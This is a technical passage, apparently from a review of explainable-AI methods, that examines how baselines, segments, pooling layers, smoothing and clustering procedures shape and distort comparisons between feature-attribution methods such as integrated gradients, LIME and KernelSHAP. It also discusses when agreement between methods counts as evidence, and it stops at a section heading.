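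The choice of baseline can have a large effect on the maps. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) explained 500 ImageNet photographs with three baselines and scored the maps by how well their top-ranked pixels supported the prediction. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a zero baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy. These scores depend on the order of the pixels, so the baseline must have changed that order considerably, although the scores don't measure how similar the maps were.

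LIME explanations can also contain zeros because only the highest-scoring features were reported. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reported only the top ten features for each prediction. In a table with 50 features, 40 would have no score, and software that fills the gaps with zeros would produce 40 zeros for every applicant. With integrated gradients, the number of zeros varies with the applicant's values. A similarity measure that counts shared zeros would treat them as agreement, even though the two methods may have produced them for unrelated reasons.

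### Segments and patches

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP usually give every pixel in a segment the same score, so their maps take on the outlines of the segments. A segmentation program draws these outlines using only the photograph, so the network being explained determines each segment's score but not its shape.

In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much a method's maps change when its settings change. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs, two standard classifiers (GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) and a robust version of each, trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. All four networks classified every photograph correctly.

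When Bansal and colleagues reran LIME with a new random seed, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the old and new maps averaged only 0.56 for ResNet-50, but the directions of the edges in the two maps correlated strongly. They attribute this correlation to the segments, which impose "a strong structural bias" on the maps. A new seed changes the segments' scores but not their boundaries. If LIME and KernelSHAP use the same segments, their maps will therefore be similar on a measure that responds to edges, even if the two methods score the segments quite differently. Comparing one score per segment avoids this problem.

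Occlusion leaves a square trace. It slides a grey square across the image and records the drop in the prediction at the square's centre. If any overlap with an object lowers the prediction, a square $p$ pixels wide highlights an area up to $s + p - 1$ pixels wide for an object $s$ pixels wide. For a 19-pixel object, the area is up to 23 pixels wide with a 5-pixel square and up to 71 with a 53-pixel square. Bansal and colleagues saw this growth with a 19-pixel tennis ball on a black background. With an 84-pixel ball, squares of up to 29 pixels left the map blank because covering so little of the ball hardly changed the prediction.

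### Grain

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) used a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, to measure how grainy heatmaps are. Broad patches consist mainly of low frequencies (long waves), while differences between neighbouring pixels need high frequencies (short waves). Averaged over 1,000 photographs, heatmaps from gradient-based methods had more power at high frequencies than those from perturbation-based methods such as occlusion and RISE. Activation-based methods such as Grad-CAM fell in between. The pattern held for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

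This is evidence that a method's kind of computation leaves a trace on its explanations, but part of that trace comes from the method's resolution. A method that covers large patches can't show differences between single pixels, whatever the model does. A fairer comparison would have both kinds of method score the same units.

Muzellec and colleagues trace much of the grain to layers that shrink the image inside a convolutional network. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, often four, so the whole gradient passes back to that one position and none reaches the other three. Average pooling would pass a quarter of the gradient to each. Filters that skip positions have a similar effect, because a filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers every other pixel twice and the rest once. In a ResNet50, high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling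 layer, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced it. An untrained network showed much the same pattern as a trained one, so the grain does not come from training.

The grain also seems to carry little information about the model. When Muzellec and colleagues filtered it out, the gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the input almost as well as before. On ResNet50, filtering raised a faithfulness score, which is higher when a map's top pixels affect the prediction, from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients and from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy inputs, rose from 0.23 to 0.37, so the averaging had evidently left much of the grain in place. Muzellec and colleagues chose the strength of each filter to maximise this score, though on other photographs. A second quality metric hardly changed, but they found that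 it is biased towards grain, since random maps scored higher on it when they contained more fine detail.

However, vanilla gradients are not always grainy. Bansal and colleagues found that those of their robust classifiers were fairly smooth and showed the outlines of objects. The robust ResNet-50 has the same layers as the standard one, so the layers alone do not make a gradient map grainy, and training matters too. Someone who recognised vanilla gradients by their grain would miss those of robust networks and of any linear model whose weights vary smoothly across the image.

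### Smoothing and random variation

SmoothGrad should reduce grain because fluctuations that differ between noisy copies tend to cancel when averaged. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that using more than 50 samples changed little. Bansal and colleagues checked this by comparing maps from 50 samples with maps from 100 to 800. The table gives the average SSIM and the results for other settings.

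| Method | Comparison | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 50 samples with 100 to 800 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | Square of 53 pixels with 52 and 54 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion | Square of 29 pixels with 5 to 53 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME | One random seed with four others | 0.56 | 0.67 |

For GoogLeNet, the SmoothGrad figure was only 0.64, so maps that look stable to the eye can differ a good deal when compared pixel by pixel. The rows are hard to compare because SSIM also depends on how much of a map is blank and how noisy it is. Within a row, the scores differ between the two networks, which shows that a method's stability depends on the model.

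Bansal and colleagues also varied SmoothGrad's noise level. For the standard networks, maps at a standard deviation of 0.2 differed greatly from maps at 0.1 and 0.3. In the example where the two ResNets differed most, more noise made the robust network's maps smoother and the standard network's maps grainier. SmoothGrad's tendency to produce smoother maps therefore depends on the settings and the model, whereas the zeros in integrated gradients maps follow from the formula.

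Smoothing can also hide differences between models. In one example, the SSIM between the standard ResNet's plain gradient and the robust ResNet's was 0.52. Replacing the standard ResNet's gradient with SmoothGrad raised it to 0.67 at 50 samples and 0.74 at 800. Bansal and colleagues warn that such maps could lead users to think the two networks behave alike. But noise lowers SSIM, so removing it may instead reveal an existing resemblance. SSIM alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

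Unlike the other traces, random variation can't be detected from a single LIME map, only by running LIME again with a new seed. Averages over many images hide it almost completely. Bansal and colleagues averaged LIME's score on a quality test over 1,735 photographs, and changing the number of superpixels made this average vary 130 times as much as changing the seed did. But averaging over that many photographs shrinks independent random errors by a factor of about 42. If the number of superpixels has the same effect on every photograph, that effect is only about three times the typical random error in a single explanation. Averaging therefore isolates a method's systematic structure well, but it is a poor guide to how far one explanation can be trusted.

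*Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) found that random starting weights and randomly chosen training batches leave noise in the gradients of convolutional networks, often stronger than the signal. The noise also affected SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, and it included broad patches as well as fine grain. Unlike LIME's sampling error, this noise stays the same when we rerun the method on the same network, so a researcher who studies only one trained network could mistake it for a trace of the method or for something the network learned from the data.

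### A trace of brightness that several methods share

Different methods can also leave the same trace. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions highlight what a model has learned or just what stands out in the image. They trained networks on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each class, so it did not help. The third had no watermark.

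The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the class. If attributions mainly reflected what a network had learned, these networks should have given the watermark much more weight than the others.

Clark and colleagues found that five attribution methods gave a watermark only slightly more importance when it had predicted the class in training than when it had appeared equally often in both classes. They divided the average absolute score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for images with a watermark and 1 for the same images without it, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark accounted for 45% to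 67% of the variation in the ratio, and whether the watermark had predicted the class accounted for 2% to 3%.

The attributions could still be correct about the models despite these figures. A network can respond to a watermark that is unrelated to the class, and a correct attribution would then highlight it. Networks trained on images without watermarks did slightly worse on images that contained one, so the watermark did affect their predictions. Taking absolute values also discards a possible difference, namely whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or against it.

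In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks. The pictures and the accuracy stayed practically the same, but for several methods the watermark now scored lower than the same area without it. The delta in integrated gradients (input minus baseline) would produce this result. Suppose all pixels have the same average derivative, the watermark's pixels have a value of 0.9, and the image averages 0.45. With a baseline of zeros, which stands for black, the ratio of the watermark's average attribution to the image's is 0.9/0.45 = 2. After the reversal, the same baseline stands for white, the values are 0.1 and 0.55, and the ratio is 0.18.

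Gradient SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation with a small $\epsilon$ (LRP-$\epsilon$) reacted the same way. Gradient SHAP multiplies by the distance from a baseline, and LRP-$\epsilon$ nearly equals gradient × input in ReLU networks, so both contain a factor like the delta. Integrated gradients itself showed no clear shift for networks trained without watermarks. The other two methods, deconvolution and another version of LRP, still scored the watermark higher, much as an edge filter would.

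A second study, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, brightened or darkened whole images. Four of the five methods, all except deconvolution, gave more weight to lightness in bright images and less in dark ones, again largely regardless of the training data.

So integrated gradients and LRP-$\epsilon$ can both highlight a bright watermark that the network barely uses, because both multiply by pixel values. Their agreement would come from the image and the shared multiplication. Clark and colleagues did not test vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME or KernelSHAP. Judging by the formulas, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad should depend much less on the colour code, since neither multiplies by the input. Repeating the reversal with these two methods would test that prediction.

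### Can a classifier recognise the source of an explanation?

A researcher can train a classifier to identify the source of an explanation instead of looking for one trace at a time. *Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* (2022) trained "secondary" networks to identify which of several "primary" networks a heatmap came from. They succeeded for several attribution methods, and for both plain convolutional networks and ResNets. Some methods shared fingerprints, while others had unique ones.

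The source identified was the network, so the result is evidence that the model leaves structure in its explanations. The same design can also test whether methods leave traces. We would apply all five methods to the same predictions, train a classifier to identify the method behind each explanation, and test it on new explanations. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The test needs several controls:

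- **New inputs:** If the same photographs appear in training and testing, the classifier can memorise what each method does with each photograph.
- **New models:** The fingerprint study makes this control essential. A classifier that has seen only one network may have learned how each method looks on that network.
- **The same units and scale:** Vanilla gradients and integrated gradients have different units, so without rescaling, the size of the scores could be enough to tell them apart.
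- **New settings:** A classifier trained on integrated gradients with a black baseline should also face integrated gradients with a blurred one. Otherwise it may recognise the default baseline and not the method.

Even with new inputs and models, trivial cues could explain a high success rate. A LIME or KernelSHAP map built from 50 segments has at most 50 different values, compared with tens of thousands in a map that scores each pixel separately. Many exact zeros among the pixel scores suggest integrated gradients with a black baseline, and strong differences between neighbours suggest vanilla gradients. A few lines of code could use these cues to sort many maps by method. The cues come from the methods, but they mostly reflect the output format and reveal little about the theory behind the methods.

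A useful comparison is therefore a second classifier that uses only simple statistics, such as the range, the number of zeros and the number of distinct values. If the full classifier does no better, it has probably learned nothing beyond these statistics. Researchers can also remove the cues by averaging all maps over the same segments, leaving out features at their baseline value and replacing scores with ranks. If the classifier can still tell the methods apart, that is better evidence that they assess the model differently.

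The choice of models limits how accurately a classifier can identify the method behind an explanation. In the earlier linear example, vanilla gradients matched SmoothGrad exactly, and the other three methods matched each other. A classifier couldn't separate the methods within either group, so it could identify at most one method from each, or two of the five (40%). On non-linear models, if the classifier often confused LIME with KernelSHAP but rarely with SmoothGrad, that would indicate that LIME and KernelSHAP leave similar traces.

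The reverse inference is much weaker, because a classifier can exploit differences too small to matter. Suppose two methods agree on every important feature, but one gives irrelevant features exactly 0 and the other gives them 0.001 because of sampling error. Their scores could have a correlation above 0.99, and a classifier could still tell the methods apart every time.

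## Grouping methods by clustering and dimensionality reduction

Unlike a classifier trained to recognise methods, clustering and dimensionality reduction (which maps items by similarity) do not need explanations labelled with the method that produced them. Whether a resulting group reflects a shared theory depends on what the points represent and on what the algorithm would have returned for unrelated methods.

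### Points can stand for methods or for explanations

Suppose five methods each explain the same 500 predictions. A researcher can join each method's explanations into one long list and compare the five lists. Each point then represents a method, as in Covert and colleagues' map for the census data, and a cluster is a group of methods. The researcher can also treat all 2,500 explanations as separate points. The explanations in a cluster may then share an input or a class instead of a method.

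*SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022) includes a toy model that shows how this happens. The model receives four features of random noise and returns the largest of the first three. Vanilla gradients therefore returns (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 0), depending on which feature is largest. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros attributes the whole output to that same feature, so dividing its scores by their total produces the same three lists. If we cluster the explanations from both methods, we get three perfect clusters, one for each feature that can be largest. Every cluster contains both methods in equal numbers, so the clusters describe the model's behavior and don't separate the methods.

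Most researchers who cluster explanations want to find groups of cases with similar explanations. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) calls this technique supervised clustering. It groups people by their SHAP values instead of their raw data, which puts all features in the units of the model's output and keeps features the model doesn't use from affecting the groups. An earlier paper, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), used the technique to compare two attribution methods on 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study, and found that SHAP gave better clusters than standard path attributions. This comparison shows which method is more useful for finding subtypes of a disease, but not whether the two methods give similar explanations. *SUBPLEX*, by Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2018), presents an interactive tool for exploring such groups.

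On images, explanations can also cluster by position. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, found that clusters of attribution maps for photographs of skin lesions mostly reflected where the attribution fell. An unusual structure at the bottom of a lesion could share a cluster with a ruler at the bottom of the photograph. They therefore clustered each map together with its photograph and advise analysing one class at a time. *Less is More* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which clustering by visual similarity separates two instances of the same feature because they are oriented differently.

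Differences between inputs can thus hide differences between methods. One remedy is to rescale all explanations and then, for each prediction, subtract the average explanation across all methods from each method's explanation. The result shows how each method differs from the others.

### A tree of the five methods

Average-linkage hierarchical clustering builds a tree, called a dendrogram, from the bottom up:

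1. Treat every item as a cluster of its own.
2. Merge the two closest clusters, where the distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs with one item in each.
3. Record that distance as the height of the merge, and repeat until one cluster is left.

We can apply this to the two functions we worked out by hand earlier, $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) and $x_1x_2$ at (2, 1). For each method, we join the rescaled scores from both functions into a vector of four numbers. The table shows these vectors and the Euclidean distances between them.

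| Method | Joined scores | To vanilla gradients | To SmoothGrad | To integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67) | 0 | 0.073 | 0.236 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$ | (0.62, 0.38, 0.33, 0.67) | 0.073 | 0 | 0.247 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.67, 0.33, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP and LIME | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.333 | 0.287 | 0.236 |

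KernelSHAP and LIME merge at a distance of 0, and vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad merge at 0.073. Integrated gradients is on average 0.236 from the first pair and 0.241 from the second, so it joins KernelSHAP and LIME. The two remaining clusters merge at 0.287.

The division between methods that measure contribution and methods that measure sensitivity is less clean than it looks in the dendrogram, which shows the height of each merge but not how close the next-best merge was. Integrated gradients joined its cluster by a margin of 0.005. That margin comes entirely from SmoothGrad's noise, because as $\sigma$ goes to zero, SmoothGrad becomes vanilla gradients and the tie is exact.

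The choice of predictions matters just as much. If we replace $x_1x_2$ with $x_1^2x_2$ at the same input, (2, 1), the pair of vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad merges with the pair of KernelSHAP and LIME at a distance of 0.200, and integrated gradients joins last, at 0.292. If we join each method's three explanations into one vector of six numbers, the distance between any two of vanilla gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP is exactly 0.333.

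### Cutting the same points with k-means

The k-means algorithm produces a flat grouping instead of a tree. The user chooses the number of clusters, $k$. The algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until no item changes cluster. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance between items and their centres.

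For the five methods and $k = 2$, the algorithm can stop at either of two groupings. One puts integrated gradients with KernelSHAP and LIME, for a total squared distance of 0.0397. The other puts it with vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad, for a total of 0.0405. The starting centres determine which grouping a run returns, so software usually runs the algorithm from many starts and keeps the grouping with the smallest total.

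The algorithm always returns the number of clusters that the user requested. A common way to choose that number is the silhouette. For one item, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette is close to 1 for an item deep inside its cluster and close to 0 for one on the border. An item alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. When integrated gradients is grouped with KernelSHAP and LIME, its silhouette is 0.02. The average over the five methods is 0.55 for that grouping, 0.59 if integrated gradients moves to the other cluster, and 0.68 if it forms a third cluster alone. The average is therefore highest with three clusters, and the two-cluster grouping with the higher average is not the one that is better by k-means.

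K-means also fixes the similarity measure to Euclidean distance. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that this measure ignores the ranking of the features, and instead groups explanations by rank distance around medoids, which are actual explanations used as cluster centres. However, it first takes absolute values, so explanations with opposite signs can fall in the same cluster.

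### Maps of explanations

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from each column of scores and finds the direction along which the points spread out most. Each later direction is the one with the most remaining spread at right angles to all earlier ones. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives a map.

For the five methods, the first direction accounts for 78% of the variance and the second for the other 22%. Two directions are enough here because each pair of rescaled scores sums to 1. Along the first direction, vanilla gradients is at −0.18, SmoothGrad at −0.13, integrated gradients at 0.00, and KernelSHAP and LIME at 0.15. The second direction separates integrated gradients, at 0.14, from the other four methods, at −0.07 to −0.01, so integrated gradients is not simply a compromise between the other two pairs.

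A two-dimensional PCA plot never places two points further apart than they are in the original data. A gap in the plot is therefore real, but two neighbouring points may be far apart in a direction that the plot leaves out. This risk is greater when the two plotted components explain a smaller share of the variance. A method with very large scores can also determine the first component by itself.

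Two other popular techniques, t-SNE and UMAP, try to preserve neighbourhoods instead of distances. t-SNE turns the distances $d_{ij}$ from point $i$ into probabilities of choosing each other point $j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It sets each width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. It then scatters the points on a plane, computes similar probabilities from their positions there, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points by pulling linked ones together and pushing others apart.

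Because the widths adapt to how crowded each region is, t-SNE tends to spread out tight groups and shrink loose ones. Cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters therefore mean little on a t-SNE map, and both techniques can give different layouts for different settings or random starts. Neither is useful for five points. With 2,500 explanations, a map can suggest that neighbours tend to share a method, but counting neighbours in the original scores is safer because the result does not depend on a layout. If an explanation's ten nearest neighbours come from the same method as it does much more often than the 20% expected by chance, the method has a detectable effect on the scores.

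A map can also contain structure that its designers put there. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, combined six attribution methods for a language model that classifies patients with Alzheimer's disease, and displayed the results with UMAP. They wanted to reduce the differences between methods, so one version of their training includes the penalty

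$$\lambda_5\sum_i (u_{i1}-u_{i2})^2$$

where $u_{i1}$ and $u_{i2}$ are the two coordinates of point $i$. The penalty pulls every point towards a single diagonal line. Points that line up on such a map are evidence that the penalty worked, but not that the six methods agree.

### Repetition within one method

When one method explains many predictions, far fewer of its explanations may be distinct. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, treated each explanation as a small model that can make its own predictions. From 500 explanations, they selected a few that together reproduced the original model well, adding the one that helped most at each step. They did this separately for several methods, including vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, and tested the procedure on 12 datasets. On many datasets, five explanations predicted the original model's output on new data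 about as well as all 500.

If 500 explanations largely repeat a handful of patterns, they provide much less evidence than 500 independent ones. If a clustering tree hardly changes when we drop some of the predictions, it may be stable only because the remaining predictions repeat the same patterns. Checking whether the tree holds on other datasets and models is a stricter test.

However, the result does not prove that the 500 explanations form five clusters, because Seppäläinen and colleagues selected explanations by how well they predict, and two linear models with different coefficients can predict equally well when features are correlated. On census data about income, even a single linear model for the whole dataset predicted new cases better than the full sets of local ones, though it was accurate enough for only about 60% of the data points. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest using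 the selected sets to compare attribution methods. For example, one could check whether the few explanations selected for LIME have nearly the same coefficients as those selected for KernelSHAP.

SLISEMAP, the source of the toy model above, creates the explanations and the map at the same time. Each data point gets its own linear model, which must also predict well for the point's neighbours on the map. The algorithm minimises

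$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} W_{ij}\,L_{ij}$$

plus a penalty on large coefficients. $L_{ij}$ is the error of point $i$'s linear model at point $j$, and the weight $W_{ij}$ falls as the distance between the two points on the map grows. A setting called the radius fixes the overall spread of the map. On data about house prices in Boston, a small radius put all houses in one dense cluster, and a large one broke them into many small clusters. Björklund and colleagues chose a value of 3.5 because values between 3 and 4 gave the most accurate local models.

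They then checked the Boston map by running k-means on the coefficients of the linear models, and the clusters matched those on the map. This is weak confirmation, because points that are close on the map have nearly the same weights and so must have similar linear models. Using a match between clusters and a map as evidence is similarly circular whenever both come from the same scores. Linear models from distant parts of the map also fit some houses about equally well, so the positions of those houses were partly arbitrary.

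### Groups that also appear after shuffling

Researchers who use clustering need to check what their procedure returns when the data contain no real clusters. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, checked this for 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the data in 100 ways and, for each split, trained models with 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy was about 98% throughout. Each point in the clustering was one model's average explanation over 200 patients. Bensmail ran k-means separately on the LIME and SHAP explanations and used the silhouette to choose the number of clusters.

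LIME explanations formed two groups in all 100 splits, one for strongly and one for weakly regularised models. SHAP explanations formed three groups in 56 splits, two in 19, and four or more in 25. The LIME and SHAP groupings had a boundary at nearly the same strength of regularisation. They matched for 72% of the models, compared with the 68% that would match LIME's grouping if every model were put in LIME's larger group.

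Bensmail concludes that the explanations change gradually with the strength of regularisation and that k-means cuts this continuous path into pieces. A simple calculation supports this. Points spaced evenly along a line have no groups, yet their average silhouette is 0.63 when k-means cuts them into two clusters and 0.59 with three. The SHAP explanations had an average silhouette of 0.665 with three clusters, and nearly the same with four or five.

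In a separate experiment, Bensmail randomly reassigned the labels "tumour" and "normal" before training, so that the models could learn nothing useful. The procedure still found two clusters on average, so finding clusters does not by itself show that the models learned anything useful. Cosine similarity between explanations distinguished the real models much better. Every pair of real explanations had a cosine above 0.5, compared with 51% and 67% of pairs in two shuffled versions.

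K-means can produce clusters that don't correspond to real categories. In an artificial dataset containing two interchangeable copies of one signal, 50 models divided their reliance between the copies in different proportions. K-means returned five clusters, in which the first copy received an average of 98%, 74%, 49%, 32% and 5% of the signal's attribution. Models can combine the copies in a continuous range of proportions, so the five clusters don't reflect five distinct categories in the dataset.

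In Bensmail's results, a joint clustering of LIME and SHAP would also depend on the similarity measure. For matching groups of models, the average LIME and SHAP explanations had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 but shared about 23 of their top 30 genes. Clustering by cosine would probably separate the two methods, while clustering by top genes might not. Part of the gap may come from LIME spreading its scores more widely, over the equivalent of 604 to 620 genes by one measure of concentration, compared with 266 to 366 for SHAP.

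### Trees of methods that score training data

Schoenegger and Roth's study of training-data attribution, which scores training documents instead of input features, is a fuller example of clustering with one point per method. Its 12 methods fall into four paradigms, based on whether they use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or overlapping words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models on five tasks each and built average-linkage trees from 1,000 documents per model-task combination.

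Clustering trees built with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the geometry of the representations behind the scores, clearly separated methods based on gradients, embeddings and word overlap. In trees built with rank correlation of the scores, only the two embedding methods formed a distinct group. CKA also paired a method based on word overlap with one based on attention patterns, although their rankings were only weakly related.

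Schoenegger and Roth used cophenetic correlation to test whether the trees were stable. The cophenetic distance between two methods is the height at which they first join the same cluster. To measure how similar two trees are, cophenetic correlation compares these distances for every pair of methods. Across different models and tasks, the average correlation was 0.80 for trees based on CKA and 0.71 for trees based on Spearman correlation. For CKA, changing the task altered the trees more than changing the model did. Trees for the same model but different tasks correlated at 0.79 to 0.84, while trees for the same task but different models correlated at 0.84 to 0.97.

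Two trees can have a cophenetic correlation around 0.8 and still place individual methods differently. Our two trees of the five feature-attribution methods have a correlation of 0.83, although integrated gradients joins KernelSHAP and LIME in one and joins last in the other. Most of the correlation comes from the two closest pairs, which merge early in both trees. A reader interested in a particular method therefore needs to check where it joins in each tree.

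Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within paradigms. It was high even between ordinary gradient methods and a variant that adjusts gradients for the curvature of the loss, although their rankings had almost no correlation on average. These rankings probably agree for some test documents and are reversed for others. The test fits a separate regression for each test document, and the regression can use a negative weight, so a method that exactly reversed another's ranking would count as perfectly predictable. With only one predictor, an accuracy of 75% requires a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5, so an average near zero suggests a mix of positive and negative correlations. Schoenegger and Roth instead take the result as a sign that methods can agree on pairs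 of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking.

The study is only an analogy for feature attribution. Three of the four gradient methods use the same gradient with different scaling, so their representations are almost bound to be similar. LIME and KernelSHAP have no comparable representation behind their scores. Schoenegger and Roth argue that comparisons of feature-attribution methods do not carry over to training-data attribution because the mechanisms are so different, and the same caution applies to carrying their results over to feature attribution. The study's design does carry over, since it sorts methods into paradigms by the information they use and repeats the clustering across models, tasks and measures.

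### Controls for a study of feature attribution

A researcher who wants to test whether theory predicts the clusters should write down the theoretical families before computing any explanations. The adjusted Rand index then measures how well the clusters match them. It counts the pairs of methods that both groupings put together and corrects for chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{shared pairs} - \text{expected pairs}}{\text{maximum pairs} - \text{expected pairs}}$$

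The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. In the worked example, cutting the first tree into two clusters separates vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad from the other three methods. These clusters match a grouping by sensitivity and contribution exactly, so the index is 1. If the methods are instead grouped by gradients and perturbations, two pairs of methods are together in both groupings, compared with 1.6 expected by chance and a maximum of 4, so the index is (2 − 1.6)/(4 − 1.6) = 0.17. A researcher who chose the criterion after seeing the tree could report whichever result looked better.

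Even the perfect match is weak evidence. Five methods can be divided into groups of two and three in only ten ways, so a random division would match one time in ten. With ten methods in two families of five, it would match one time in 126. Explaining more predictions does not help, because the number of methods stays the same. Adding near-copies of a method does not help either, because they would cluster together under almost any theory.

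Shuffling the names of the methods separately for each prediction, then repeating the whole analysis, shows what the procedure would return if the methods were interchangeable. Shuffling the training labels and retraining the models tests whether the clusters depend on what a model has learned. They do not if the methods form the same clusters on models that learned nothing useful. Bensmail, who wanted to find groups of models, treated clusters under shuffled labels as a warning. Such clusters would partly support a claim of method-specific structure, provided that common inputs, scales or baselines do not explain them.

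Scores from different methods also need a common scale and common units before clustering, such as one score per image segment. The researcher should repeat the analysis with several similarity measures and with resampled inputs, and report how often each merge recurs. In the worked example, leaving out each of the three explanations in turn gives three trees. KernelSHAP pairs with LIME, and vanilla gradients with SmoothGrad, in all three trees, so these pairs are stable across this small sample. The position of integrated gradients is not stable, since it joins KernelSHAP and LIME in two trees, by margins of 0.005 and 0.0005, and joins last in the other.

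A cluster suggests a cause that an experiment can test. Mikołajczyk and colleagues noticed that one of their clusters contained photographs with black frames. When they added such frames to other photographs, 22% of the predictions switched from benign to malignant. The equivalent test for attribution methods is to vary their settings and include each version in the clustering as a separate point. If KernelSHAP with a blurred baseline is closer to integrated gradients with a blurred baseline than to KernelSHAP with a black baseline, the tree is grouping explanations by baseline.

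## What agreement between related methods is worth as evidence

People who run several attribution methods often trust an explanation more when the methods agree on it. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several methods give the same explanation of a prediction.
2. The methods would be unlikely to agree if the explanation were wrong.
3. Therefore, the explanation is probably right.

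The philosopher Hudson calls arguments from agreement convergence arguments. We rely on one when we believe several witnesses because their accounts match. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they discussed the event before testifying, and agreement between attribution methods is similarly weakened when they share a baseline or a regression.

### The argument at its strongest

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, set conditions that agreement must meet before it counts as evidence. Let $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ be the explanations that two methods give for case $x$, let $d$ be the distance between two explanations, and let $y$ be a case that differs enough from $x$. They require

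$$d\bigl(A(x), B(x)\bigr) < \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad d\bigl(A(x), B(y)\bigr) > \varepsilon'$$

The left inequality expresses ordinary agreement. The right one rules out agreement that would occur whatever the case, such as between two methods that highlight the centre of every photograph. The user sets both tolerances to suit the context. The methods must also have the same goal, and each must be robust by itself, which means giving similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones. Schuster and Boge argue that SHAP, LIME and saliency maps seem prone to different errors, so a result they share is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

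These conditions can reject a correct method. On a linear model, vanilla gradients returns the same attributions for every input, which correctly measures sensitivity but violates the requirement that explanations differ. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions, but a user would need to know a lot about the model to recognise one.

Two methods can also meet the conditions while sharing an error. With a black baseline, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP both give black pixels a score of zero. Their explanations still vary between photographs and between networks, so the two methods could meet every condition and both miss a black shape that the network relies on. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that existing studies show only that failing the conditions damages trust. No study has yet tested how strongly meeting them correlates with correct explanations.

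### Agreement on a screen

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool based on the argument. The tool shows the scores of TreeSHAP (a fast way to compute Shapley values for decision trees), KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for the same random forest. Squares on top of the scores show how many of the forest's decision rules involve each range of feature values. Users judge agreement by eye, and the paper describes agreement as "a practical indicator of explanation robustness".

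On German Credit, all three methods scored savings below 100 Deutschmarks as a sign of bad credit risk, and many rules supported this. For "other installment plans", the three methods agreed but the rules indicated the opposite effect, so Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about that feature.

The agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values and LIME uses the same kind of regression as KernelSHAP. The rules are a better check because the tool reads them directly from the trees, without masks or a baseline. But they are flawed too, because each rule counts equally whether it applies to three applicants or three hundred.

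In the tool's defence, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues say that agreement between methods does not make a model correct, fair or causally valid, and only shows that the methods describe the model in compatible ways. All three specialists who tried the tool agreed it would help them avoid trusting a model too much.

### How much a second method adds

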